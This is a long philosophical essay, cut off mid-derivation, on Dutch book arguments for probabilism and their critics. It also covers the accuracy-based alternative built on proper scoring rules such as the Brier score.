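Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, describes a man, Cináed, whose credence is 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.2 that it won't. Suppose his fair prices match his credences. He will then accept £60 for a bet that pays £100 if it rains, and £20 for a bet that pays £100 if it doesn't. If he sells both, he takes in £80 but has to pay out £100, because exactly one of the bets wins. He loses £20 whether or not it rains, so it doesn't matter how often it rains where he lives.

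Cináed could decline both deals, since these are his fair prices. Pettigrew distinguishes the prices at which a person may trade from the better prices at which, on this view of betting, she must. But if a customer offers Cináed £65 and £25, each offer is £5 above his fair price, so he must accept both, and he still loses £10.

The Dutch book theorem generalises the example. If a person's prices break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss.

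### The proof, axiom by axiom

Suppose that for any proposition, a person names a price at which she will buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the proposition is true. If her prices violate either of the first two probability axioms, a single ticket is enough to guarantee her a loss.

- No negative prices: if her price for a ticket is −10p, she will pay someone 10p to take it from her. She has lost 10p already, and she owes another £1 if the proposition is true.
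- Tautologies cost £1: if her price for a ticket on a tautology is 90p, she will sell it for 90p and must then pay £1. If her price is £1.10, she will buy it for £1.10 and get only £1 back.

A football fan violates the addition rule by being 0.4 confident of a home win, 0.2 confident of a draw, and 0.5 confident that one or the other will happen. In the Dutch book that *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* constructs against these credences, the fan buys a ticket on a home win for 40p and a ticket on a draw for 20p, and sells a ticket on "home win or draw" for 50p.

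| Result | Home-win ticket | Draw ticket | Ticket sold on either | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | +60p | −20p | −50p | −10p |
| Draw | −40p | +80p | −50p | −10p |
| Away win | −40p | −20p | +50p | −10p |

The fan wins £1 on one of the separate tickets exactly when he owes £1 on the combined one, so the payouts always cancel and only the difference in prices remains. If a and b are the prices for two propositions that can't both be true, and r is the price for "one or the other", he loses a + b − r when r is less than a + b. When r is greater than a + b, the bookmaker reverses all three deals and the fan loses r − a − b.

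### The same theorem as geometry

De Finetti had a way of seeing all this at once, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* explains. Treat Cináed's credences as the point (0.6, 0.2). Do the same with the truth, writing 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. If it rains, the truth is the point (1, 0), and if it stays dry, it is (0, 1). The coherent credences are the weighted averages of these two points, such as

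0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3).

Together they form the straight line between the two points, and Cináed's point lies off it.

With more propositions there are more coordinates. The weighted averages of all the possible truth-value assignments then fill out a shape that mathematicians call their convex hull. Suppose a person's prices c lie outside this shape, and let c* be the point in it nearest to c. We can write a book of bets as a list of stakes S, positive where she buys and negative where she sells. If w is the assignment that turns out to be true, her gain is

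S · (w − c),

which means that we multiply each stake by the truth value minus the price and add up the results. Now choose the stakes S = c − c*. Her gain becomes

S · (w − c*) − |S|²,

where |S| is the distance from c to c*. The first term is never positive, because the whole shape lies on the far side of c* from her. So she loses at least |S|² whatever happens.

The nearest coherent point to Cináed's is (0.7, 0.3), which gives S = (−0.1, −0.1), so he should be made to sell equal amounts of both bets, and he loses 0.02. Multiplying the stakes by 1,000 gives the two £100 bets and the loss of £20. The point (0.7, 0.3) is also closer to the truth than Cináed's whether or not it rains. Arguments from scoring rules rely on this fact and don't involve betting.

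### Why the argument needs a converse

The theorem alone gives no one a reason to be coherent. Hájek points out that it leaves a "gaping loophole", because it does not rule out sure losses for coherent people too. He compares this with warning people that they will eventually die if they break some rule, when everyone who keeps the rule will also die.

The converse theorem is that if a person's prices obey the axioms, no set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman proved it independently in 1955, Kemeny in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* and Lehman in *On confirmation and rational betting*. Lehman mentions that bookmakers themselves called a book that loses whatever happens a "dutch book".

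If c lies inside the shape, it is a weighted average of the possible truth-value assignments w. Averaging her gains S · (w − c) with the same weights gives S · (c − c) = 0. Her gains therefore can't all be negative, so she at least breaks even in some possible case.

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* states a stronger converse, that a coherent person is also safe from any book on which she might lose and can't win. This is too strong, because someone with credence 1 in rain will pay £1 for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. She can then only break even or lose £1, yet her credences obey the axioms. Abner Shimony proposed in 1955 that rational prices should also exclude such bets. Kemeny showed that this requires an additional axiom, which he called "highly controversial". The axiom forbids certainty about anything that logic doesn't guarantee. As Hájek notes, it conflicts with the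 usual account of learning, on which a person becomes certain of what she has observed.

### What counts as a sure loss?

Both theorems depend on which cases we count as possible. The second axiom, as stated so far, covers only truths of logic. "Nothing is red and green all over" is a necessary truth but not a truth of logic, so a person can price a ticket on it at 90p without breaking the axioms. Anyone who buys that ticket from her is bound to gain 10p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two repairs. We can strengthen the axiom to cover all necessary truths, or leave it alone and count only losses that a bookmaker could inflict by a mechanical formula.

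Strengthening the axiom creates a problem with unproved truths. Before Fermat's Last Theorem was proved, a careful mathematician might have had credence 0.9 in it. If she had sold a ticket on it for 90p, she would certainly have lost 10p. But if the theorem had been false, she would have lost by buying instead, and no bookmaker could have known which bet would lose. So if a sure loss has to be one that somebody can foresee, she broke the strengthened axiom without facing a sure loss. We also can't require a mechanical method for finding the loss and still cover every logical truth, because no such method can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth.

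Names cause similar trouble. George Orwell was Eric Blair, and most philosophers think this identity is a necessary truth. A reader who has never heard of Blair might sell a ticket on it for 20p. Mahtani observes in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* that this reader loses in every metaphysically possible world, but perhaps not in every world that is possible as far as he knows. She also considers counting only the worlds in which a person has her actual credences. The theorem would then require people to be certain of their own credences. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.5, but who is only 0.9 sure that it is 0.5, will sell a ticket on "my credence in rain is 0.5" for 90p and lose 10p in every world that counts.

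In geometrical terms, these readings disagree about which points w to include. For any given list of points, prices are open to a sure loss exactly when they lie outside the shape. So the theorem and its converse both hold as long as the axioms and the definition of a sure loss use the same list, but the mathematics doesn't determine which list to use. Mahtani thinks no choice is satisfactory, and concludes that such theorems can't justify any principle of rationality.

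What the theorem proves also depends on which bets are permitted. Kemeny and Lehman allowed only finitely many bets. A person whose credences are coherent today can still be open to a sure loss if she also bets tomorrow, after revising her credences in the wrong way.

### Changing one's mind

A conditional credence is a credence in one proposition on the supposition that another is true. We calculate it as

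c(A | E) = c(A and E) / c(E).

Conditionalization is the rule that a person who learns E, and nothing more, should take her old credence in A given E, c(A | E), as her new credence in A. David Lewis devised a betting strategy against people who plan to update in any other way, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

Suppose Anna's credence is 0.5 that the barometer will fall tonight and 0.4 that it will fall and rain will follow. Her conditional credence in rain, given a fall, is therefore 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. But she plans to ignore the barometer and keep her credence in rain at 0.7. Tonight a bookmaker sells her three bets, all at her fair prices:

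- £1 if the barometer falls and it rains, for 40p.
- 80p if the barometer doesn't fall, for 40p.
- 10p if the barometer falls, for 5p.

She has paid 85p. If the barometer doesn't fall, she gets back 80p and has lost 5p. If it does fall, she collects 10p from the third bet and sells the bookmaker a ticket on rain for 70p, her new fair price. If it then rains, she wins £1 on the first bet and owes £1 on the ticket. If it stays dry, neither pays. Either way she has received 80p in total and lost 5p.

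The first two bets together amount to buying a ticket on rain for 80p, with a refund if the barometer doesn't fall. Anna buys at 80p and plans to sell at 70p, so she would lose 10p if the barometer fell. The third bet turns this possible loss into a certain loss of 5p. In general, the certain loss is the gap between her conditional credence and her planned one, multiplied by her credence in E. Brian Skyrms later proved the converse, that people who plan to conditionalize are safe from strategies of this kind.

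These results are about plans. If Anna had no plan and just found in the morning that her credence was 0.7, the bookmaker would not have known which bets to sell her the night before. Hájek replies that the bookmaker might have sold her the right bets by luck, and she would still have lost. That is true, but in that case no one could have told from her credences on the first evening that she was exposed to the loss.

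The possible pieces of evidence must also exclude one another, as Gallow emphasises in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*. Suppose a friend rolls a die and will tell Anna either "four or less" or "three or more". Her credence that the die shows three or four is 1/3. Whichever she hears, conditionalizing on it raises that credence to 1/2. So a bookmaker can buy a ticket on "three or four" from her for about 33p and sell it back for 50p, and she loses even though she followed the rule. She can avoid this loss by conditionalizing instead on the fact that her friend said one thing and not the other, since the friend can't say both. Rescorla's *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022) extends Lewis's theorem to cases where what a person takes herself to have learned may be false.

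### Infinitely many bets

The addition rule applies to two propositions at a time, and repeating it covers any finite number. Countable additivity extends the rule to an infinite list of propositions A₁, A₂, A₃, …, no two of which can both be true. It requires the infinite sum c(A₁) + c(A₂) + c(A₃) + … to equal the credence that one of them is true.

In a lottery that picks one whole number, with every number equally likely, a ticket pays £1 if its number is drawn. A person who treats all the numbers alike must price each ticket at zero, because at any higher price, enough tickets would together cost more than £1. These prices satisfy the ordinary axioms of probability, but if she gives away a ticket for every number, she is certain to owe somebody £1.

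De Finetti still rejected countable additivity, because it rules out the seemingly sensible opinion that all the numbers in such a lottery are equally likely. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, reports that giving up the axiom has a strongly paradoxical consequence, although a much weaker rule is enough to block it.

People who accept the axiom can also face infinite books. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* recounts an example of Vann McGee's in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The first bet pays £3 if the first toss is tails and costs £1 if it is heads. The second costs £4 if the first toss is tails and pays £12 if the first tails comes on the second toss. The third costs £12 if the first tails comes on the second toss and pays £32 if it comes on the third, and the series continues this way. Each bet has an expected profit of £1, but anyone who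 takes them all ends up £1 down. If the first toss is tails, they win £3 and lose £4. If it is heads, they lose £1 on the first bet, and any prize they win later is lost on the next bet. They lose the same £1 if the coin never lands tails.

Lopez-Wild attributes the problem to prizes that grow without limit. The first n bets in McGee's book have an expected profit of £n, but the whole series has a certain loss of £1. If we allow only infinite books whose running totals stay within some fixed limit, McGee's book is excluded and the one against the lottery bettor remains. Under that restriction, countably additive credences are safe from Dutch books, but merely finitely additive ones are not.

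*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) argues more broadly that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases. In one of its puzzles, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and will have Eve expelled from the Garden only if she eats infinitely many of them. Eve does better to eat each piece, whatever she does about the others, but eating them all leaves her worse off than eating none. If this is right, a person can reasonably approve of every bet in an infinite book and still refuse the whole book. The dispute doesn't affect the case for the ordinary axioms, because a book against someone who breaks them needs at most three tickets.

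### Coherent prices that lose money

Kemeny, Lehman and their predecessors proved that incoherent prices allow a sure loss from finitely many simultaneous bets and that coherent prices don't. The theorem doesn't settle whether exposure to such a loss makes a person's credences irrational. It also doesn't single out a particular distribution. Cináed could protect himself from a sure loss equally well by moving to 0.7 and 0.3, to 0.6 and 0.4, or, even during a monsoon, to 0.01 and 0.99.

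Coherence does not protect a bettor from losing. Someone who posts prices of 60p for red and 40p for black in the urn with 70 red balls is coherent, so no opponent can be certain of beating her on the next draw. She still loses about £100 over 1,000 draws to anyone who keeps buying red. A sure loss can also be better than a likely one. Hájek would rather lose a penny for certain than face a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

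To fault the price of 60p, we need some information about the urn. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to add it by replacing the possible truth-value assignments with the possible chances. Suppose Anna knows that either 70 or 80 of the 100 balls are red. The weighted averages of the two chances run from 0.7 to 0.8, and 0.6 is outside that range. If she posts 60p, an opponent who buys has an expected gain of at least 10p per draw in either case, and over a long enough series she is practically certain to lose. This argument relies on the long run again, and it still allows her any price from 70p to 80p, or any price from nothing to £1 if she knows nothing about the urn.

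## Does exposure to a sure loss make credences irrational?

Cináed's credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain guarantee him a £20 loss only if a bookmaker offers him both bets and he accepts them. As Hájek sets out the argument, getting from the theorem to probabilism requires three further claims. A person's betting prices must match her credences, a Dutch book at those prices must expose her to a loss, and that exposure must make her irrational. Probabilists also want the irrationality to be epistemic rather than just practical. Hájek illustrates the difference with David Christensen's fantasy of "Bayesian Thought Police" who torture everyone whose credences break the axioms. Coherence would then be prudent, but the torture wouldn't show that incoherent credences were defective as opinions about the world.

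### Refusing to bet

Cináed can keep his £20 by declining the bets, and he may never meet a bookmaker who would offer them. Hájek points out that people can avoid any possibility of a painful death in Venice by never going there, but that this is hardly a reason to stay away. It matters how likely the death is. If Cináed thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that anyone will ever offer him this pair of bets, his expected loss is a five-hundredth of a penny, and the probability axioms don't require him to worry more than that.

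One reply is to imagine that the person has no choice about betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave in 1976. In it, a person must post prices and then accept whatever bets an opponent chooses, as de Finetti's bookmaker must. Jackson and Pargetter argued that a person who cares only about money would be irrational to post incoherent prices here, and that the same verdict applies to people who are free not to bet.

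Kennedy and Chihara (1979) rejected both steps in *The Dutch book argument*. Even when betting is compulsory, an incoherent person may have good reason to think she is safe. For example, her opponent might be able to exploit her only if he recognised some very complicated logical truth, or he might choose the side that loses him money. Neither possibility protects her from an opponent who is skilled and determined to win, but even then, the price it is wise to post can differ from the credence it is rational to have.

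Suppose Anna must post a price at which she will buy or sell tickets that pay £1 if a mathematical conjecture is true. Her evidence supports a credence of 0.8. She knows that the conjecture is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, and that her opponent has worked out which. If she posts 80p, he is certain to take all her money, since he can trade as many tickets as he likes. If she posts £1, he can take it only if the conjecture is false. So she should post £1, even though it would be foolish to be certain that the conjecture is true.

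Ramsey remarked that someone who walks to the station is betting that the train will run. This doesn't make compulsory betting an everyday condition, because nobody asks the traveller how confident she is and then chooses which side of the bet she has to take.

### The Czech book

Cináed's prices also allow him a guaranteed profit. If he buys the two £100 bets for £60 and £20, instead of selling them, he pays £80 and collects £100. Anyone who takes the other side of every bet in a Dutch book is guaranteed a gain, and Hájek calls the reversed set of bets a Czech book. Only incoherent people can find one at their own fair prices. So there seems to be an equally good argument that everyone should be incoherent.

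Hájek's remedy is to count every bet that is either fair or favourable by a person's credences. The theorem considers only bets at exactly the person's fair price, but someone who would pay £60 for a bet will gladly pay £50. Cináed can still suffer the same guaranteed loss, because fair bets are still included. A coherent person still can't suffer one, because each bet has an expected gain of zero or more by her credences, and so does the whole set, whereas a set that guaranteed a loss would have a negative expected gain.

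However, a coherent person can now make a guaranteed profit. If Cináed changed his credences to 0.7 and 0.3, he would refuse to sell the bets for £60 and £20 but would happily buy them at those prices. He would expect to gain £10 on each and be certain to gain £20 altogether. Incoherence still exposes people to a loss that coherent people avoid, but incoherent people are no longer the only ones who can make a guaranteed profit.

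Some coherent people would pass up this profit. If Cináed had credences of 0.1 and 0.9, he would turn down the rain bet at £60. But he would expect to gain £70 from the other bet alone, which is more than the certain £20 from taking both.

### Do acceptable bets add up?

The football fan whose credences break the addition rule loses 10p for certain only if he makes three bets. Each is acceptable to him by itself, and the argument assumes that all three are acceptable together. This is the package principle, on which the value of a collection of bets is the sum of the values of the individual bets. Frederic Schick and Patrick Maher both reject it, because a bet's value to someone can depend on the other bets she has made.

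In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, a person has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. She might risk $2 on either of two bets to try to win enough for a newspaper, but she won't risk all $4 on both because she might then have to walk home. The usual reply is that the prizes should be in units of utility instead of money. But the standard way to define utilities is Ramsey's, and as Hájek says, anyone who relies on it already has an argument for probabilism, so the Dutch book argument may be superfluous.

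Utilities also don't help when placing one bet affects the chance of winning another. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood, but he knows she hates him betting on politics. Suppose he would pay 80p for a ticket on Labour, or 90p for a ticket on her good mood. Once he has bought the Labour ticket, he might think the other is worth only 50p. The pair is then worth £1.30 to him, although the separate prices add up to £1.70.

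If we ignored bets that interfere with each other like this, a person whose only incoherent credences were about such matters would escape every Dutch book, so the theorem would no longer cover everyone who breaks the axioms. In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, Schwarz replies that if the axioms govern our credences about propositions we can safely bet on, they should govern the others too, because they are meant to be general rules of consistency. He quotes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who thought that the laws of probability ought to be the same for planets as for ball games. Schwarz adds that someone who breaks the addition rule for one pair of propositions will break it for many others.

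This deals with the wife's mood but not with the fan. His three tickets don't affect one another's chances, and he may value every penny equally. Still, as Schwarz acknowledges, it isn't clear why the fan should accept all three deals if he cares about his total winnings.

### Expected utility with incoherent credences

Brian Hedden disputes an earlier step, that a credence of 0.6 makes £60 the fair price for a £100 bet. Hedden thinks we should maximise expected utility even when our credences are incoherent. Pettigrew applies this rule to Cináed. If he sells the £100 bet on rain for £65, he loses £35 if it rains and gains £65 if it doesn't, so the expected utility of selling is

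0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8.

Declining has an expected utility of 0. According to the Dutch book argument, he must sell because £65 is more than £60, but Hedden's rule requires him to refuse.

At what price would he be indifferent? If the price is x pounds, a buyer's expected gain by Cináed's credences is 0.6(100 − x) − 0.2x, which is zero when x is 75. The same calculation gives £25 for the bet on no rain. In general, if a person's credence in a proposition is a and her credence in its negation is b, her price for a £1 ticket on it is

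a/(a + b).

Her prices for the proposition and its negation therefore always sum to £1. Although Cináed's credences in rain and no rain are incoherent, his prices for bets on them sum to £1, so nobody can make a Dutch book against him with these two bets.

The price a/(a + b) equals the credence a only if a + b = 1 (or a is zero). Hedden uses the name Negation Coherence for the requirement that a + b = 1. It follows from the probability axioms, so anyone who assumes that credences match fair prices has already assumed a significant part of probabilism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia observes.

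Pettigrew first proposes replying that a person with incoherent credences may follow either rule. Cináed may then sell both bets at a sure loss. Pettigrew thinks credences are irrational if they permit such choices, even if they don't require them.

Pettigrew supports this by showing that expected utility can give an incoherent person contradictory instructions. Suppose someone must buy one of two bets, each costing £4. One pays £10 if it rains, and the other pays £10 if it doesn't. Her credence is 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. But when she also considers whether it will be windy, her credence is 0.2 in each of the two rainy possibilities and 0.3 in each of the two dry ones. If she ignores the wind, the rain bet has an expected gain of £2 and the other has none. If she takes the wind into account, these figures are reversed. Pettigrew concludes that maximising expected utility is permitted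 but not required, since nobody can be required to do two incompatible things. Hedden replies that her credences are at fault and that the rule is still a requirement.

Intuitions about which rule is right also differ from case to case. If betting prices had to match credences, someone with credence 0.99 in both a proposition and its negation would have to pay £98 for a £100 bet on the proposition. Under Hedden's rule, he should pay no more than £50, which is surely better advice for someone equally confident of winning and losing. But suppose Dima and Esther both have credence 0 that it will stay dry, while Dima's credence in rain is 0.01 and Esther's is 0.99. Under Hedden's rule, both should pay anything up to £100 for a £100 bet on rain, because neither gives any weight to the outcome in which she would lose. Yet it seems reasonable for Dima to refuse to pay £99 for a bet she thinks has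 a 1% chance of winning.

Pettigrew's other reply, which he calls bookless, accepts Hedden's rule and looks for a different kind of bad choice. Hedden had an example of incoherent credences that expose nobody to a Dutch book under his rule. In terms of a football match, a person's credence is 0.8 in "home win or draw", 0 in an away win, 0.7 in a home win, and 0 in "draw or away win". Pettigrew asks what she would choose if someone offered her one of these two payments:

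| Result | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Home win | £78 | £74 |
| Draw | £77 | £74 |
| Away win | £77 | £75 |

Option A pays more than option B whatever happens. But A's payment depends only on whether the home side wins, so by her credences its expected utility is 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6. B's payment depends only on whether the away side wins, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2, and she chooses B. Her choice is wrong for the same reason that accepting a Dutch book is wrong, which is that another available option would leave her better off in every case.

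Pettigrew proves that Hedden's rule can lead people into such choices unless their credences are a probability distribution multiplied by some positive number no greater than 1. Cináed could be an exception, because his credences of 0.6 and 0.2 are 0.75 and 0.25 multiplied by 0.8. If all his other credences are scaled down by the same factor, so that his credence in every tautology is 0.8, he will choose exactly as a coherent person with credences of 0.75 and 0.25 would.

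Pettigrew faults Cináed by returning to his intuition about Dima, that prices should match credences when a person has zero credence in the negation. Cináed would then sell a £100 bet on "rain or no rain" for £80 and lose £20 for certain. But someone who sticks to Hedden's rule can reject this exception, and then Cináed's choices are not open to practical criticism, even though he is only 0.8 confident of a tautology.

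### Inconsistency without a bookmaker

Many philosophers think the guaranteed loss only reveals another fault. Ramsey thought it absurd that a person's choices should vary with "the precise form in which the options were offered him", as they would if his opinions broke the laws of probability. He mentioned only afterwards that a cunning bettor could exploit this. Skyrms takes the laws of probability to be conditions for evaluating bets consistently, however we describe them. Brad Armendt calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency", which means evaluating the same thing in two different ways at once.

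The fan seems to be a clear example. He prices a ticket on "home win or draw" at 50p, but prices separate tickets on "home win" and "draw" at 60p in total, even though the two together pay out in exactly the same cases. This is odd whether or not there are any bookmakers, so it doesn't matter that he could refuse to bet or might end up on the winning side.

But if the fan rejects the package principle, he can deny that the two separate tickets are worth 60p to him as a pair. And when a person breaks the axioms over a single proposition, it is hard to find two evaluations. For example, a mathematician who was 0.9 confident of Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved it put one price on one ticket. We could say the ticket was equivalent to £1 in cash, but Hájek asks whether failing to recognise this is inconsistency or just a lack of logical omniscience.

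Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, brings the test closer to logical inconsistency. On her account, people are incoherent if they would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. Cináed fails this test because he would lose £20 whatever "rain" meant. The reader who sells a ticket on "Orwell is Blair" for 20p passes it because his loss depends on whom the two names refer to.

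The inconsistency in these accounts is still between evaluations of bets, which Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, finds unsatisfying. Someone who is more confident of rain than of "rain or snow" has made an intellectual mistake, and it is hard to believe that the mistake is fundamentally in her preferences. It would be if credences were just betting preferences, as de Finetti's definition implied, but Christensen points out that this view is hard to reconcile with probabilism. A strong belief in rain normally goes with a strong belief in "rain or snow" and with a preference for prizes that depend on rain. Probabilism is worth defending as a norm only because the first connection can fail, and Christensen sees no reason to think that the second can't fail too.

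Colin Howson and Peter Urbach tried to make the argument work without assuming that anyone is willing to bet. They identify a credence of 0.6 in rain with the judgement that 60p is the fair price for a ticket, one that favours neither buyer nor seller. If Cináed judges that 60p is fair for a ticket on rain and 20p for a ticket on no rain, he contradicts himself, because someone who buys both is certain to gain 20p. But this account gives the wrong result for Anna. Her credence in the mathematical conjecture is 0.8, yet she knows that 80p isn't the fair price, because the ticket is worth £1 if the conjecture is a logical truth and nothing if it is a logical falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a person might have credences without having the concept of a fair bet.

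### Christensen's simple agents

Christensen proposes that credences justify evaluations of bets without being identical to those evaluations. A credence of 2/3, he says, "sanctions as fair" odds of two to one, whether or not the person is willing to bet. In 1996 he said that it does so other things being equal. Maher objected that a set of odds may be bad because other things weren't equal, in which case the credences needn't be at fault.

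To avoid this, Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, considers only "simple agents", people who care only about money and value every pound equally. The argument then goes as follows.

1. If a simple agent's credences break the axioms, some set of bets at odds matching those credences guarantees him a loss.
2. His credences justify him in regarding each of those odds as fair.
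3. Odds that someone offers him together are defective if they allow a guaranteed loss.
4. If his credences justify a defective set of odds, they are themselves defective.

A simple agent values the millionth pound as much as the first, so winning one bet doesn't change the value to him of winning another. Christensen knows that there are no simple agents. He thinks the conclusion extends to everyone else because the simple values only help us see a defect that was already in the credences.

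Maher also objects to how the argument combines bets. Suppose a simple agent has credence 1/3 in some proposition and 1/3 in its negation. If he sells a ticket on each for 33p, he takes in 66p and has to pay out £1. Someone who thinks these credences are reasonable, perhaps because there is so little evidence either way, can grant that the credences justify each sale but deny that they justify the two together. Maher argues that Christensen needs a further premise to rule this out, and that defending the premise by appealing to the addition rule would beg the question.

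Christensen replies that he needs only the general idea that a person's beliefs should fit together, which appeals to people who have never thought about the addition rule. The idea does appeal to them, but it doesn't determine how beliefs should fit together, so the person with credences of 1/3 and 1/3 could accept it too. Weatherson, in *Begging the Question and Bayesians*, agrees with Maher that arguments like Christensen's tend to beg the question against their most interesting opponents. He adds that the same criticism applies to the argument Maher prefers, which starts from rational preferences.

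Susan Vineberg objects that "sanctions as fair" is vague, and that the ways of making it precise bring preferences back in. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point. Credences justify a bet only in combination with desires, so the simple agent's losses show at most that his credences and desires are a bad combination. The same credences might not harm someone with different desires. Incoherence would not harm even a simple agent if the only bookmakers he met offered him Czech books, which are sets of bets that guarantee him a gain.

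Schwarz's post answers part of this. For any person with incoherent credences, he imagines a counterpart who has the same credences but cares only about the money she will make from the deal in front of her, and who always maximises expected utility. A bookmaker offers her the bets of a Dutch book one at a time, and she takes them all. Schwarz argues that it is irrational to make choices that add up to an avoidable, guaranteed loss. The counterpart's desires are strange but not irrational, and she chooses correctly given her desires and credences, so her credences must be irrational. Whether credences are epistemically rational doesn't depend on what a person wants, so the original person's identical credences are irrational too.

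That last step is plausible, and it explains why a lesson about people with odd desires might apply to everyone. But Schwarz has some reservations about the claim that the counterpart chooses irrationally. She doesn't care about her total winnings, so it is unclear why an overall loss should count against her. If she did care about the total, we would need the package principle to explain why she accepts every deal.

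Hedden's objection applies here too. A counterpart of Cináed who maximised expected utility would price the two £100 bets at £75 and £25, so she would refuse to sell the rain bet for £60 and would lose nothing. Christensen's second premise has the same weakness. A simple agent with credence 1/3 in a proposition and 1/3 in its negation is equally confident of both, so by Hedden's rule the fair price for a ticket on either is 50p. A price of 33p for a ticket on the proposition would be fair if he were twice as confident that it was false as that it was true.

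## Do scoring rules give a better argument than bets?

If Cináed prices his bets by Hedden's rule, his credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain need never cost him money. But they are further from the truth than 0.7 and 0.3 would be, whether or not it rains. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce built an argument for probabilism on facts of this kind. He called it nonpragmatic because it rests on the inaccuracy of incoherent credences and doesn't involve bets. It requires a scoring rule, a formula that penalises a stated credence according to how far it is from the truth.

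### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed the best-known scoring rule in 1950 for weather forecasting. A credence of x in a proposition gets a penalty of (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false. If Anna's credence in rain is 0.7, her penalty is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. The penalty for several credences is the sum of their separate penalties.

Suppose her credence is p but she states x. By her own credences, her expected penalty is

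p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what she says, and the second is zero only when x equals p. She therefore expects the lowest penalty from stating her actual credence, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a person with credence 0.6, who expects a penalty of 0.24 if she says 0.6 and 0.2425 if she says 0.65.

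Without the squares, the score would reward people for overstating their confidence. If the penalty were the distance itself, 1 − x for a truth and x for a falsehood, the expected penalty would be p + (1 − 2p)x, which falls as x rises whenever p is above ½. The person with credence 0.6 would expect a penalty of 0.48 if she were honest, 0.47 if she said 0.65, and only 0.40 if she claimed to be certain.

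Calibrated forecasters can have different Brier penalties. The Bali forecaster who says 0.7 every day averages a penalty of 0.21, while her rival who checks the sky averages about 0.15.

### Accuracy dominance

One set of credences dominates another if its total penalty is lower in every possible case. Under the Brier score, 0.7 and 0.3 dominate Cináed's credences:

| Credences in rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
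|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 | 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

The saving of 0.02 is the squared distance from Cináed's credences to the nearest coherent ones, which was also his sure loss in the geometrical proof of the Dutch book theorem. De Finetti presented the betting and scoring arguments in parallel. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that both lead to the same concept of coherence.

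De Finetti's theorem for the Brier score has two parts:

- If a person's credences are incoherent, some coherent credences dominate them.
- If her credences are coherent, no other credences dominate them.

The second part is essential because, by a theorem of Hájek's, other incoherent credences also dominate an incoherent person's credences. For example, Cináed could lower his penalty in both cases by moving to 0.65 and 0.25. A sure improvement therefore doesn't by itself favour coherence. But other credences dominate 0.65 and 0.25 in turn, and only coherent credences are never dominated.

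Predd and colleagues prove both parts for every continuous proper scoring rule under which any misstatement raises the expected penalty, assuming that the person has finitely many credences and that her total penalty is the sum of the separate ones. Their proof replaces squared distance with a more general measure. Let h(x) be the penalty that a person with credence x expects if she is honest, which is x(1 − x) for the Brier score. For any such rule, the graph of h is an arch. The tangent to the arch at x gives the penalties for credence x, because its height at 1 is the penalty if the proposition is true and its height at 0 is the penalty if it is false. The distance from x to another point y is the gap between this tangent and the arch at y, which is (x − y)² for the Brier score. By this measure, the coherent credences nearest to an incoherent set are closer than that set to every possible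 assignment of truth values, just as with squared distance.

Adding up penalties looks much like the package principle, which many critics of the Dutch book argument reject. But *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss, 2021) and *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity* (Pettigrew, 2022) show that the argument doesn't need to add penalties. The restriction to finitely many credences is harder to remove. *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains* (Nielsen, 2022) describes it as a significant weakness compared with Dutch book arguments, and develops two arguments for the infinite case. As with Dutch books, the result depends on which cases count as possible. *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic* (Dethier) argues that a concern for truth alone doesn't justify considering only the cases that classical logic allows.

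Joyce needs two more claims to get from the theorem to probabilism. He needs to claim that accuracy is all that matters in judging credences epistemically, and that it is irrational to hold credences when others are certain to be more accurate. The argument then covers a case that practical criticism could not. If Cináed is only 0.8 confident of every tautology, his choices may be faultless, but his credence in "rain or no rain" is sure to receive a penalty of 0.04, while a credence of 1 would receive none.

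### Scores as betting losses

Suppose Anna will have one chance to buy a ticket on rain, at a price that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and £1. She buys if the price is below her credence x. We can compare her with someone who already knows whether it will rain. If it rains, he buys at any price q and gains 1 − q. She misses this gain when the price is above x, so on average she falls short of him by

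∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) dq = (1 − x)²/2.

If it stays dry, he buys nothing. She buys when the price is below x and loses what she paid, so her average shortfall is

∫₀ˣ q dq = x²/2.

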